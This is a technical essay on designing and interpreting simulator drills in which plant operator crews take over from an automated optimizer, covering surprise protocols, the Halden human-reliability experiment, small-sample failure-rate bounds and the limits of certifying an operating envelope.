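A lead-in is the safer choice for a drill meant to predict performance in the plant. In a lead-in, the crew does other work at the simulator while the optimizer runs for the last hour before takeover. The crew's actions in that hour may change the plant, so testers should save the simulator's state at each crew's takeover and measure the time available from there. If operators notice trouble and switch the optimizer off early, testers should count that as a result rather than discard the run. To learn how much the type of start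 affects performance, testers can give half the crews a paused start and half a lead-in to the same state.

### The dispute over automation and failure

A lead-in uses a lot of simulator time, and one argument for it is that people who rely on automation handle its failure worse. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of professional operators in complex plants. Those who think it is call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supports them. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. Few of those studies used real operators in complex workplaces.

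Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation instead of falling. The researchers found none of the predicted effects on workload or on how crews handled the failure, and they advised caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

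Several researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They argue that the automation in the experiment, a computerized procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, never failed. A relief valve did not close, but the procedure system kept working. A working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more automation might help more.

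They also object that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important in a given situation, but not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that, with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference in how crews handled the failure. Because Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, they could not compare it with performance after a failure. The crews' ratings of their own loss of touch did follow the lumberjack prediction.

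These objections weaken the evidence against the effect but provide no evidence that it occurs in real plants. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Later articles mainly debate what should count as a failure of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and describe three aviation events that a narrow definition does not cover. They also propose a classification of failures, which van Paassen, Landman and colleagues complement with another in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (2024). Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), discusses how the concept becomes less useful as the boundaries of the system widen. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*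 (2024) emphasises displays, which should make the automation's state and behaviour clear to the crew both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" but an unsafe event still follows.

In a takeover drill, the optimizer itself must fail or stop. If testers trip a pump while the optimizer keeps running, they learn only how well the crew copes with the optimizer's help, which was also the problem with the stuck-valve experiment. The optimizer can stop with a clear message, freeze while its display still shows it as active, or keep acting on a false reading until the crew switches it off. In the last case, the takeover begins when the crew switches it off, and testers should record the delay before that separately.

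An optimizer can work as designed and still leave the crew in a difficult situation, so some drills should contain no fault. For example, the crew might have to switch the optimizer off because the operators of the neighbouring unit have asked for steady operation.

### What driver takeovers reveal about time

Many takeover experiments concern cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The "time budget" is the time between the request and the limit, much like the time available in a plant. "Takeover time" runs from the request only to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from earlier studies. Researchers have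 suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds.

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome first improves and then worsens as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. They do better as the budget comes to exceed the time they need. An unnecessarily long budget makes the outcome slightly worse, mainly because the takeover is less efficient and comfortable, but also because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Nobody has yet fitted this qualitative curve to data, but it suggests that a plant should test warnings of several lengths instead of assuming that the earliest is best.

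People also tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. If plant crews behave similarly, the time required depends partly on the time available. A crew with an hour to spare might take 25 minutes over a recovery it could complete in 15. Testers should therefore not compare the time required in a slow state with the time available in a fast one.

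Drivers' takeover times do not apply directly to a plant. A driver's takeover time ends at the first input, whereas the time a crew needs includes everything until recovery is secure. Drivers can see most of what they need through the windscreen, but operators have to infer the condition of a column from trends, wait for it to respond to each move and perhaps send someone to a valve.

The ratio between budget and takeover time does not carry over to plants either. From the budgets that researchers suggest, Liang and colleagues calculate that an average of 6.00 seconds is left over after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In the same proportion, a plant crew that made its first valve move after 5 minutes would have about 16 minutes in all, but a distillation column might need an hour to settle.

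The review also reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. They took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average for the 520 cases. The drivers and situations were not matched, so the difference may have little to do with simulators. Still, testers should not assume that people always perform better in simulators, and should compare their drills with any real takeovers the plant has had.

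### A protocol for staged surprise

Operators should agree to the test before the first session, without knowing its details. Testers can tell them that unspecified events may occur, that they should treat everything on the screens as real unless told otherwise, and that they may withdraw. In Landman and colleagues' 2017 experiment, pilots gave written consent and received a similar instruction, and an ethics committee approved the experiment, including the false story the pilots were told. A plant can usually avoid lying, because it only has to withhold which sessions contain a takeover. Employees may find it harder than volunteers to refuse, so managers should promise in advance not to use the results in appraisals.

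Each session should begin with ordinary work. The crew takes a shift handover, fills in logs and answers the telephone while the optimizer runs. O'Hara and colleagues recommend including scenarios in which many signals arrive suddenly after a quiet period, and others that can reveal the effects of fatigue and time of day. Some sessions should therefore take place at night or near the end of a shift.

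Some sessions should also end without any event, because the crew will wait for a takeover if every session contains one. Other sessions can contain a plant fault during which the optimizer keeps running, so that an alarm does not always mean a takeover. Landman and colleagues (2023) similarly used an unexpected ground-proximity warning to distract pilots from stalls before the real test.

Testers can decide at random, separately for each session, whether it will contain a takeover, another event or nothing. A crew that has had two quiet sessions then has no more reason to expect a takeover in the third. With equal chances, the plan for four crews might look like this:

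| Crew | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No event | Takeover: optimizer drops out at a limit | Feed pump trips |
| B | Takeover: connection to the optimizer fails | No event | No event |
| C | Steam supply dips | Takeover: optimizer freezes without a message | Takeover: neighbouring unit asks for steady operation |
| D | No event | Level transmitter drifts | Steam supply dips |

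Crew D gets no takeover in three sessions, which would happen to about 30 per cent of crews. On average, a crew needs three sessions to reach its first takeover. If each session lasts two hours, that is six hours of simulator time, eight times as much as a 45-minute drill that starts from a chosen state. A plant could hardly test all its states this way, so it should use surprise takeovers for the few states that matter most and announced drills for the others.

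The people running the session can give the takeover away. An instructor who plays the field operator may sound tense just before it, or answer one crew more helpfully than another. O'Hara and colleagues recommend scripted replies to likely questions and, where possible, a double-blind procedure. In such a procedure, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know what is being tested in a given run. At a plant, a computer can trigger the takeover at a time the instructor does not know. The experts who score the recording should not know whether the crew was warned, or whether the testers consider the state familiar. An expert may recognize the state from the screens, so this blinding will be imperfect.

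Testers also need to check whether the takeover surprised the crew. They can ask operators whether they expected a takeover, when they began to suspect one and how surprised they were on a scale of 0 to 10. In their 2017 study, Landman and colleagues waited until both stalls were over to question their pilots, because asking earlier would have made the pilots suspicious. In the 2023 study, two of the 40 pilots rated their surprise below 20 out of 100. The researchers kept both in the analysis because there was one in each group. Testers at a plant should decide beforehand how to treat a crew that expected the takeover. Otherwise, they may be tempted to exclude such a crew only when it does well.

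Testers should debrief a crew soon after its last session. They tell the crew what they withheld and why, replay the trends, and let the crew try the recovery again. They should also explain that people who know a procedure can fail to carry it out when surprised, as the FAA's pilot did, so that operators do not leave thinking they are incompetent.

A full debriefing makes the takeover harder to keep secret, because crews meet at every shift handover. Testers can ask each crew to keep quiet until everyone has finished, schedule the crews close together and give them different plant states. They can also ask later crews what they have heard, and check whether those crews do better than earlier ones did from comparable states. O'Hara and colleagues recommend piloting the procedure, preferably with people who will not take part in the test.

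### How often a crew can be surprised

After its first unannounced takeover, a crew knows that takeovers are part of the test, even if testers vary when and why later ones happen. The operators will watch the optimizer more closely and probably discuss what they would do next time.

The flight experiments suggest that a second surprise is sometimes possible. In the 2017 study, some pilots had the announced stall first and the unannounced one soon afterwards. Even so, all 20 pilots said they had not expected an upset at the landmark in the surprise condition, and the order made no significant difference. Those who had the announced stall first believed that the stall part of the study was over. But a story like that works less well once the crew has discovered it was false. The 40 pilots in the 2023 study knew that the research was about stall recovery, and their average surprise rating was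 61 out of 100. In the FAA study, where the stall came during an apparently routine approach, 37 of 45 chose the highest rating on a seven-point scale. The scales and scenarios differed, but the contrast is consistent with people being harder to surprise when they know the subject of the test.

If every crew faces the optimizer-chosen state first and the familiar state second, the added surprise of the first takeover will make the optimizer's state seem harder to handle than it is. It is fairer to choose at random which state each crew faces first and to compare only the first takeovers. Testers can use later runs for questions that depend less on surprise, such as whether recovery is still possible when a valve sticks.

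A plant with five shift crews gets only five first surprises, too few to establish a high success rate with much confidence. Staff turnover slowly provides new crews, and a long interval may restore some of the surprise for the old ones, though none of these experiments tested that. The optimizer will also sometimes drop out unexpectedly in the real plant. For each such takeover, the plant should save the trends, the operators' actions and their account of what they were doing just before. If crews regularly respond more slowly in these cases than in comparable drills, the drills were not surprising enough.

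## Deciding how many crews are needed and what their results show

The managers of a plant with five shift crews should know how much they can learn from five results before they book simulator time. The most useful published guide is an experiment with 14 crews of nuclear operators. All of the crews completed a task in its ordinary form, but half failed when the instruments they normally relied on gave no warning.

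### The Halden experiment

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a given task. Nuclear safety assessments use these estimates, but different methods can give very different estimates for the same task. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* compares the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor, without seeing the results. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance.

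All 14 crews held operating licences and came from one plant with two reactors. Each crew spent three days at Halden and ran four scenarios, a basic and a complex version of each of two accidents. The order of the scenarios was designed to limit the effects of learning. The researchers logged the crews' actions and the plant's behaviour, filmed the runs and interviewed the crews. A former shift supervisor rated each performance from 1 to 5. The crews had only three members, fewer than their plant would have on hand in an emergency, and they worked at computer screens instead of their usual panels.

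One accident was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor flows through tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into that supply, and the crew has to find the leaking generator and isolate it. In the basic version, all 14 crews did so. In the complex version, a steam line broke just before the tube did, and the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak did not show it. Seven of the 14 crews failed the task as the researchers had defined it.

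All of these crews eventually isolated the generator, but they failed because they took too long. For some tasks, including this one, the researchers based the time limit on what trainers expected, such as 25 minutes from the rupture, rather than on when the generator would overfill. NRC concedes that this can make the definition of failure somewhat artificial. In its summary, NRC says that all crews accomplished the basic task, but in the detailed results it counts one crew as over the time limit and four others as within two minutes of it. A test report should therefore give the times as well as the number of failures.

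A few crews can be enough to reveal a large effect. In a later part of the complex scenario, crews had to notice that a relief valve was still leaking after they closed it, and shut a second valve behind it within five minutes. The indicator showed the leaking valve as closed for seven crews, all of which failed, and as open for the other seven, all of which succeeded. If the indicator made no difference, a split this complete would happen by chance in only about one in 1,700 experiments.

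### Crews that recovered late

In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry. If crews cannot restore the supply, they must cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", releasing hot water from its cooling system and pumping in cold. The procedure is to start when the level in two generators falls below 12 per cent. In the complex version, two of the three level readings were faulty and would never fall that far.

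Because of simulator problems, only ten crews' runs could be analyzed. In the basic version, all ten started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. In the complex version, three did, and the other seven started it between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry. The researchers had allowed 25 minutes because they estimated that damage to the reactor core would begin then.

Many of the analysts assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would probably miss the second, and their predictions were too pessimistic. Once the generators were dry, the faulty readings became flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to see. Some crews also lost the pump they had been trying to use, which removed a competing task. Similarly, a crew taking over from an optimizer might lose production because it misreads an unfamiliar state, then understand the problem when the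 plant changes and still shut the plant down safely. Testers should record both results, but they should not make too much of a late recovery. One Halden crew had only a minute to spare, the 25 minutes was an average, and the simulator could not model core damage accurately.

The three crews that met the first deadline did not all perform well. Two started bleed and feed because reactor pressure was high, which is another trigger in the procedure, but their own earlier actions had raised the pressure. The third crew worked out that the level readings were wrong but waited too long to act. It met the deadline only because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the steam generators, which made their water last longer. The former supervisor gave this crew the lowest rating. A crew may likewise pass a takeover drill because an earlier mistake gained it time, and testers will find this out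 only if they study the recording.

### Differences between crews

The Halden crews came from the same plant and followed the same procedures, but their times varied widely. In the complex tube rupture, they took 5 minutes 50 seconds on average to reduce the reactor's pressure, with a range from 2 minutes 22 seconds to 16 minutes 26 seconds. The slowest crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump without mentioning the relief valve that would have reduced the pressure, then took five more minutes to reach the procedure step for using it.

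NRC gives two main reasons for such differences. Crews that make different early choices end up with different plant conditions, so they no longer face quite the same task. Crews also differ in how they share information, divide the work and make decisions. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes another Halden experiment in which crews with better teamwork, which included consulting one another and thinking beyond the procedure, diagnosed complex faults faster. In basic scenarios, which crews regularly practise, teamwork made no difference to diagnosis time. If a plant state chosen by an optimizer is more like a complex scenario, because no procedure quite fits it, crews that look equally good in routine training may differ considerably after a takeover.

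The researchers found it harder than they expected to explain why particular crews failed. Bye says that several causes usually acted together, and that better training could often have made up for a poor procedure. Complexity was the only factor the researchers deliberately varied, so they could isolate only its effect. Testers at a plant will have the same difficulty explaining failures if they don't do comparison runs.

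With fewer crews, the counts are even less informative. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, report a follow-up with four crews on an American plant's own training simulator. All four crews failed one task and three failed another. No crew failed the other two, but the researchers ranked one of these as easy and the other as "fairly difficult to difficult", partly because crews had problems before succeeding at it.

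### Choosing the participants

The best participants are the crews who would have to take over in the plant, with their usual supervisors and members. All of the home plant's crews took part at Halden, so nobody could pick only the strongest. A plant that cannot test every crew should choose at random, because volunteers and crews nominated by managers will probably be better or more confident than average.

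Operators are hard to release from their shifts, so researchers often use students instead. The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme with simulators at the agency and the University of Central Florida, has examined when this is reasonable. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, explains that the researchers chose tasks novices could manage and cut the number of controls on the panels by 43 per cent. They wanted the reduced panels to be as demanding for a novice as the full ones are for an operator.

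*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same type of simulator. Each person completed 12 steps, which involved checking readings, watching for changes and moving controls. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index or in their heart and brain measurements. On another questionnaire, the operators reported lower demand on a few scales. With only 18 operators, the experiment could have missed moderate differences on the other measures.

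Students could not stand in for operators in a takeover test even if their workload were identical. The researchers simplified the tasks so that students would not need an operator's knowledge, which is what a takeover drill is meant to test. A student at a reduced panel may work as hard as an operator at a full one and still not know why a column is losing level. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, also compare students with professionals, again on a simplified simulator.

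Students can still help testers prepare. In a re-analysis of some of the facility's data, NRC researchers found that students and operators had to attempt some actions repeatedly. Both groups also rated their workload lower than the physiological measurements suggested. A trial run with students or engineers could therefore expose an awkward control or a misleading questionnaire before the plant tests its crews, who will be less surprised by a second test.

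Retired operators know far more than students. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) used formerly licensed operators to check results obtained with novices. In a takeover test, however, operators who retired before the optimizer was installed may have practised manual control more than anyone now on shift, which would make their results too favourable.

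Hughes and colleagues also had an experimenter play the senior operator who directs the others. Real crews can reach the same result by many routes, so a single trained leader made the runs easier to compare. This suits an experiment on workload, but in a takeover drill it would remove some of the differences between crews that testers need to measure. At Halden, for example, poor leadership and coordination contributed to several of the slow performances.

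Operators' attitudes to automation may also affect the results. In two experiments by Watkins and colleagues, participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. A plant that tests only operators who are enthusiastic about the optimizer, or only those who are critical of it, could therefore get a misleading result.

### What a test without failures shows

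Suppose that *n* crews take over from the same state and none fails. If each crew had the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make it unlikely. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95 per cent bound, so testers who always calculate it this way will set it below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. The table also gives the chance that a test of each size would reveal a problem that makes one crew in ten fail.

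| Number of crews | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 14 | 19% | 77% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 100% |

If all five crews in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from close to zero to 45 per cent. The 45 per cent is the highest reasonably plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual one. A test with five crews is much better at exposing common problems than at showing that failures are rare. If half of all crews would fail, it would show at least one failure 97 per cent of the time.

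To keep the upper bound at 5 per cent, testers need 59 crews if none fails and 93 if one does. In the basic tube rupture at Halden, which 14 crews faced, the upper bound is 19 per cent if no crew is counted as failing and 30 per cent if the crew that exceeded the time limit is.

NRC used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumed spread of possible failure rates and adjusts it to fit the results. For no failures in ten runs, it gave a range from 0.02 to 17 per cent, while the formula above gives an upper bound of 26 per cent. The Bayesian upper bound is lower partly because the assumed spread gave extra weight to rates near zero (and near 100 per cent). Either method is defensible, but testers should choose one before they see the results. Neither can show from so few runs that failure is rare. As Bye puts it, 14 successes in 14 runs cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100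 from 1 in 100,000.

The formula treats the crews as a random sample from a very large number of crews. If a plant has only five crews and tests them all, its staff know how each crew did that day but not whether it would succeed again with a relief operator, at the end of a night shift, or after another year without manual practice. The bound also applies only to the kind of takeover tested, so fourteen successes from one calm state provide no bound for a state in which operators have half as much time.

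### Several runs by the same crew

If a plant has few crews and runs each of them several times, counting every run separately overstates the evidence, because two runs by one crew provide less information than single runs by two crews. A crew may be slow every time because its supervisor is hesitant, or fast every time because its board operator is outstanding. At Halden, the only crew that nearly missed the deadline in the basic loss-of-feedwater scenario was also among the slowest in the complex one.

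Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-crew correlation, usually written *ρ*. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the same crew's next result, and 1 if all of a crew's runs end the same way. With *m* crews and *k* runs each, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose that 12 crews do four runs each and the correlation is 0.3. The 48 runs then give as much information as 48 / 1.9, or about 25, independent runs. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11 per cent. Treating all 48 runs as independent would give 6 per cent. The calculation is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the exact chance of seeing no failures.

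The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has published a value for takeovers from an optimizer. Testers cannot estimate it from a test in which every run succeeds, because the results do not vary, but they can repeat the calculation with several values. The 48 runs are equivalent to 37 independent runs at a correlation of 0.1, 19 at 0.5, and only 12 at 1. Each extra run per crew also adds less information than the one before. At a correlation of 0.3, the runs from 12 crews can never be equivalent to more than 40 independent runs, however many each crew does.

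Repeated runs are still useful for covering different plant states and checking whether a crew that failed once fails regularly. Testers should base the main estimate on the first runs, because later takeovers will surprise the crew less.

Some errors affect every run, and adding crews will not correct them. If the simulator drains a vessel too slowly, it does so for all 12 crews and would do so for any others. Crews can also share an error because one instructor taught everyone at the plant the same wrong response. A test with 59 crews from that plant might reveal the mistake, but the failure rate it measured would not apply to another plant with a different instructor.

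### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The sump at the bottom of a distillation column holds 10 cubic metres of liquid between the 0 and 100 per cent marks on its level gauge. The column trips if the level falls to 10 per cent. After the optimizer stops, the sump loses 0.10 cubic metres a minute until the crew completes the action that secures recovery.

Operators normally keep the level at 50 per cent, but the optimizer has been running it at 25. The time available is

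- from the optimizer's state: (0.25 − 0.10) × 10 / 0.10 = 15 minutes
- from the familiar state: (0.50 − 0.10) × 10 / 0.10 = 40 minutes

Twelve crews take over from the optimizer's state without warning. They need 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 16 and 19 minutes. The testers have disabled the simulated trip so that slow crews can finish, but they count any time over 15 minutes as a failure. Two crews (17 per cent) therefore fail, and the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 44 per cent. All 12 crews succeed from the familiar state.

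The lower starting level of the optimizer's state could account for both failures, so the results do not show that the crews don't understand that state. If the crews had taken exactly as long from the familiar state, all of them would have passed with at least 21 minutes to spare. To find out whether unfamiliarity also slowed the crews, testers have to compare the times each crew needed from the two states. They should also include a state that is familiar except for a level of 25 per cent, because people tend to work faster when they have less time.

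The simulator may also have drained the sump too slowly. If the real column loses 0.125 cubic metres a minute instead of 0.10, crews starting from the optimizer's state have only 12 minutes. The crew that needed 13 minutes then fails as well, and the crew that needed 12 has no margin. With three failures, the upper bound rises to 53 per cent. The difference of 0.025 cubic metres a minute might be only 1 or 2 per cent of the flow through the column.

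One remedy is to stop the optimizer from taking the level below 35 per cent. The time available then becomes (0.35 − 0.10) × 10 / 0.10 = 25 minutes, or 20 if the sump drains at the faster rate. Both are longer than the 19 minutes the slowest crew took. But the crews' earlier times came from a different state and a tighter deadline, so the plant should repeat the test. Even if no crew fails the retest, the upper bound on the failure rate will still be 22 per cent, because there are only 12 crews. The longer time available is a good reason to think that the change helped, but 12 crews are too few to measure by how much.

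### Using the spread of times

A count of passes and failures leaves out how close each crew came to the deadline. In the example, the median crew needed 9.5 minutes and had 5.5 minutes to spare, but two of the crews that passed had only 2 and 3 minutes to spare. If the ten successful crews had all needed 14 minutes, the count would have been the same, but a delay of just over a minute would have made every crew fail.

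Testers can also use the 12 times to estimate the effect of a different deadline. They can fit a curve to the times and read off the share of crews that would need longer than that deadline. Two common choices are the normal curve, which is symmetrical, and the lognormal, which has a longer tail of slow times. Testers can calculate the average and spread of either curve from the data.

| Time available | Share of crews too slow: normal curve | Share of crews too slow: lognormal curve |
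|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13% | 12% |
| 25 minutes | 0.01% | 0.4% |

At 15 minutes, where there are data on both sides, the curves almost agree. At 25 minutes, beyond the slowest crew, the lognormal estimate is about 40 times the normal one, and 12 measurements are too few to show which curve is right. Both estimates treat the sample's average and spread as exact. If testers allow for the uncertainty in them, the estimates rise to about 0.2 per cent for the normal curve and 1.4 per cent for the lognormal. These are far below the 22 per cent bound from the retest, but the improvement comes from assuming the curve's shape, not from testing more crews.

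An extrapolation like this also assumes that the crews are independent and representative, that they would take as long with a 25-minute deadline as with a 15-minute one, and that the simulator correctly predicts the time available. The times of 16 and 19 minutes need particular care, because those crews were still working after a real column would have tripped. If the testers had left the trip on, they would know only that both crews needed more than 15 minutes. They could still fit a curve with a method that accepts incomplete times, but they would know even less about its slow end.

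The assumption most likely to fail is that slow crews differ from fast ones only in speed. At Halden, some of the crews that started bleed and feed late had not realized that the level readings were wrong. Testers should therefore find out why their slowest crews were slow. If the crew that took 19 minutes worked steadily through the right steps, its time probably belongs on the same curve as the others. If it spent ten of those minutes treating a true reading as a faulty one, another crew could make the same mistake and never correct it, and neither curve allows for that.

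## Judging whether drills could certify an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of plant states in which the optimizer is allowed to run. Certifying one would mean vouching that operators can recover the plant from every state inside it. Drills in which twelve crews take over a column from one state provide evidence about that state, but how much they show about the thousands of states around it depends on the claim being made.

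### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can drills supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| This state defeated a crew | One failed drill on a simulator that is accurate in that state | Yes |
| These states are harder than those | Comparable crews in both sets of states, with the same end state and a varied order | Yes, if the difference is large |
| Takeovers fail at no more than a stated rate across the operation sampled | States and takeover moments drawn at random, and enough crews | Only for fairly high rates |
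| Every state inside this boundary is recoverable | Tests, plus a reason to think that untested states are no worse than tested ones | Not on their own |

A single failure gives the plant a good reason to keep the optimizer out of the state where it occurred until somebody understands what went wrong, unless the cause was a simulator error or a mistake by the testers. Comparisons need more crews, but 14 were enough at Halden to reveal the effect of a misleading valve indicator. Putting an upper bound of 5 per cent on the failure rate takes 59 crews without a failure, which is more than most plants employ.

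Even a well-supported failure rate does not establish that crews can recover the plant from every state in the envelope. Suppose the optimizer spends 1 per cent of its time in a few states from which no crew can recover, and crews always succeed from the rest. Takeovers at random moments would then fail 1 per cent of the time, so a claim that at most 5 per cent fail would be true even though the envelope includes those states.

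The word "recoverable" also needs a definition, because no crew succeeds every time. A plant might require that its ordinary crews have a time margin of at least five minutes from every state, or that they succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. Without such a definition, a single failure by one crew would disprove the claim, and supporters of the optimizer could dismiss any failure as bad luck.

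### From tested points to a region

An envelope that sets a lower and an upper limit on each of ten variables has 1,024 corners, where every variable is at one of its limits. Testing five crews at each corner would take 5,120 drills, and none would start from a state inside the envelope.

The corners can still support a conclusion about the interior if difficulty changes steadily and in one direction. Suppose that lowering the level in a column always reduces the time margin, whatever the other variables are doing, and that each of the other variables also has one direction that always makes matters worse. The smallest margin in the envelope is then at the corner where every variable is at its least favourable limit:

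margin(*x*) ≥ margin(worst corner) for every state *x* in the envelope

Crews then need to do drills only at that corner, provided that engineers know which one it is.

Time available often behaves like this. In the earlier invented example, a lower sump level and a faster loss of liquid both shorten it. If the envelope allows levels from 35 to 50 per cent and losses of 0.05 to 0.125 cubic metres a minute, crews have the least time, 20 minutes, at the lowest level and the fastest loss, provided the model is right.

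The time required has no such formula, because it depends on what people notice and how they interpret it. It can be longest in the middle of the envelope, for example because one alarm masks another, so crews could pass drills at both limits and fail between them. Suppose the limits are feeds of 80 and 100 tonnes an hour. At 80, a pressure alarm sounds 4 minutes after takeover and a level alarm after 12. At 100, the order is reversed. Either way, the crew has 8 minutes to deal with the first problem before the second alarm. If the times change evenly with the feed, both alarms sound after 8 minutes at 90 tonnes an hour, and a crew busy with the pressure may overlook the level.

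The effect of a control action can also reverse. In some reactors, conversion rises with temperature up to a peak and then falls. A crew that takes over well below the peak can raise conversion by heating the reactor, and a crew that takes over well above it can do so by cooling. In both cases the crew soon sees that its action works. Near the peak, neither action has much effect, so a crew may waste time or keep heating while it waits for conversion to rise.

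A cue can also disappear. Each hot-water store in Lademann and colleagues' heating network has three thermometers. If the boundary between hot and cold water is beside a thermometer at takeover, the reading changes soon after the store begins to empty. If the boundary is between two thermometers, the readings may hardly change until it reaches the next one, and by then the crew may have lost much of its time to respond.

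In the accident at Three Mile Island, the meaning of an indicator changed with the state of the plant. O'Hara and colleagues describe how a valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Normally, a high water level in this tank suggests that the system contains plenty of water. But as pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam forced water up into the tank. Operators saw the high level and concluded that the system had too much water, when the reactor was running short. Drills in which the coolant stayed liquid would have taught them to trust that reading.

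Engineers can look for such changes before they book crews. They can start the simulator from thousands of states inside the envelope, run it without operator action, and record the order and timing of the alarms. They can also move each important control slightly to see which way the readings respond. They can then divide the envelope into smaller regions within which the alarms, responses and main cues stay the same. Crews then drill at the worst corner of each region and near the borders between regions.

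In a related proposal, Emilie Roth, a specialist in how people work with complex systems, recommends searching systematically for "edge cases", in which the people, the situation and the technology combine to expose a weakness. Her proposal appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of a 2015 expert workshop. An action that is easy in a textbook scenario may be much harder when several problems compete for the crew's attention.

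Such a search can strengthen the argument for an envelope but cannot complete it. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, point out that no formal method exists for calculating what portion of all possible scenarios a set of tests covers. It may therefore be better to shrink the envelope until engineers can explain why difficulty changes steadily inside it, even if the optimizer then saves less energy.

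### Integrated system validation

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem when they license a control room, because it has to work in far more conditions than anyone can test. The closest established practice to a takeover test is integrated system validation, in which crews operate the complete control room on a simulator. Evaluators check whether the equipment, software and people together meet their performance requirements and support safe operation. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes work for one such validation at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor with fully digital controls and displays. These validations assess the design of a control room and do not certify the range in which a learned optimizer may operate.

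O'Hara and colleagues, whose method the NRC uses as a basis for its reviews, argue that nobody can prove a design valid. As with a scientific theory, evaluators can only try to refute it, so a design passes when a demanding test fails to invalidate it. In their method, evaluators assume that performance is unacceptable unless the results show otherwise. If they instead assumed it was acceptable, a test with three crews and poor measurements would favour the design, because it would probably find nothing wrong.

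A validation supports a prediction about the real plant only if it has four forms of validity, which O'Hara and colleagues adapted from research methods in the social sciences. The table gives examples for takeover drills.

| Form of validity | Question for the evaluator | Weakness in a takeover drill |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | Do the simulator, crews and scenarios represent real operation? | All the drills start from calm states |
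| Performance representation | Do the measures and pass marks cover what matters? | Testers record whether the column tripped but not how close it came |
| Test design | Could the way the test was run explain the result? | The best crews happen to get the hardest states |
| Statistical conclusion | Do the data justify a conclusion about performance beyond the test? | Testers treat five passes as proof that failures are rare |

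Strength in one aspect of a validation cannot make up for weakness in another. For instance, an excellent simulator does not help if every scenario is easy. O'Hara and colleagues say that even a good validation has limits, because the plant may differ from the tested design and the test usually leaves out organizational influences such as safety culture. They therefore treat validation as one part of an evaluation whose other parts should support the same conclusion.

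### The dispute over statistics

Experts disagree about how far a validation should resemble a scientific experiment. O'Hara and colleagues recommend statistical tests where the data allow them, but they expect difficulties. A validation covers many conditions with only a few runs in each. Crews may also use different but equally acceptable strategies, so the average may not describe what any crew did. Where there are too few runs for statistical tests, evaluators have to judge whether the variation between crews leaves enough margin, and document their reasons.

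Fuld (2007), in *On system validity, quasi-experiments, and safety*, examines the approach itself in terms of both experimental theory and engineering practice, and concludes that it may be inappropriate as a general model of engineering validation.

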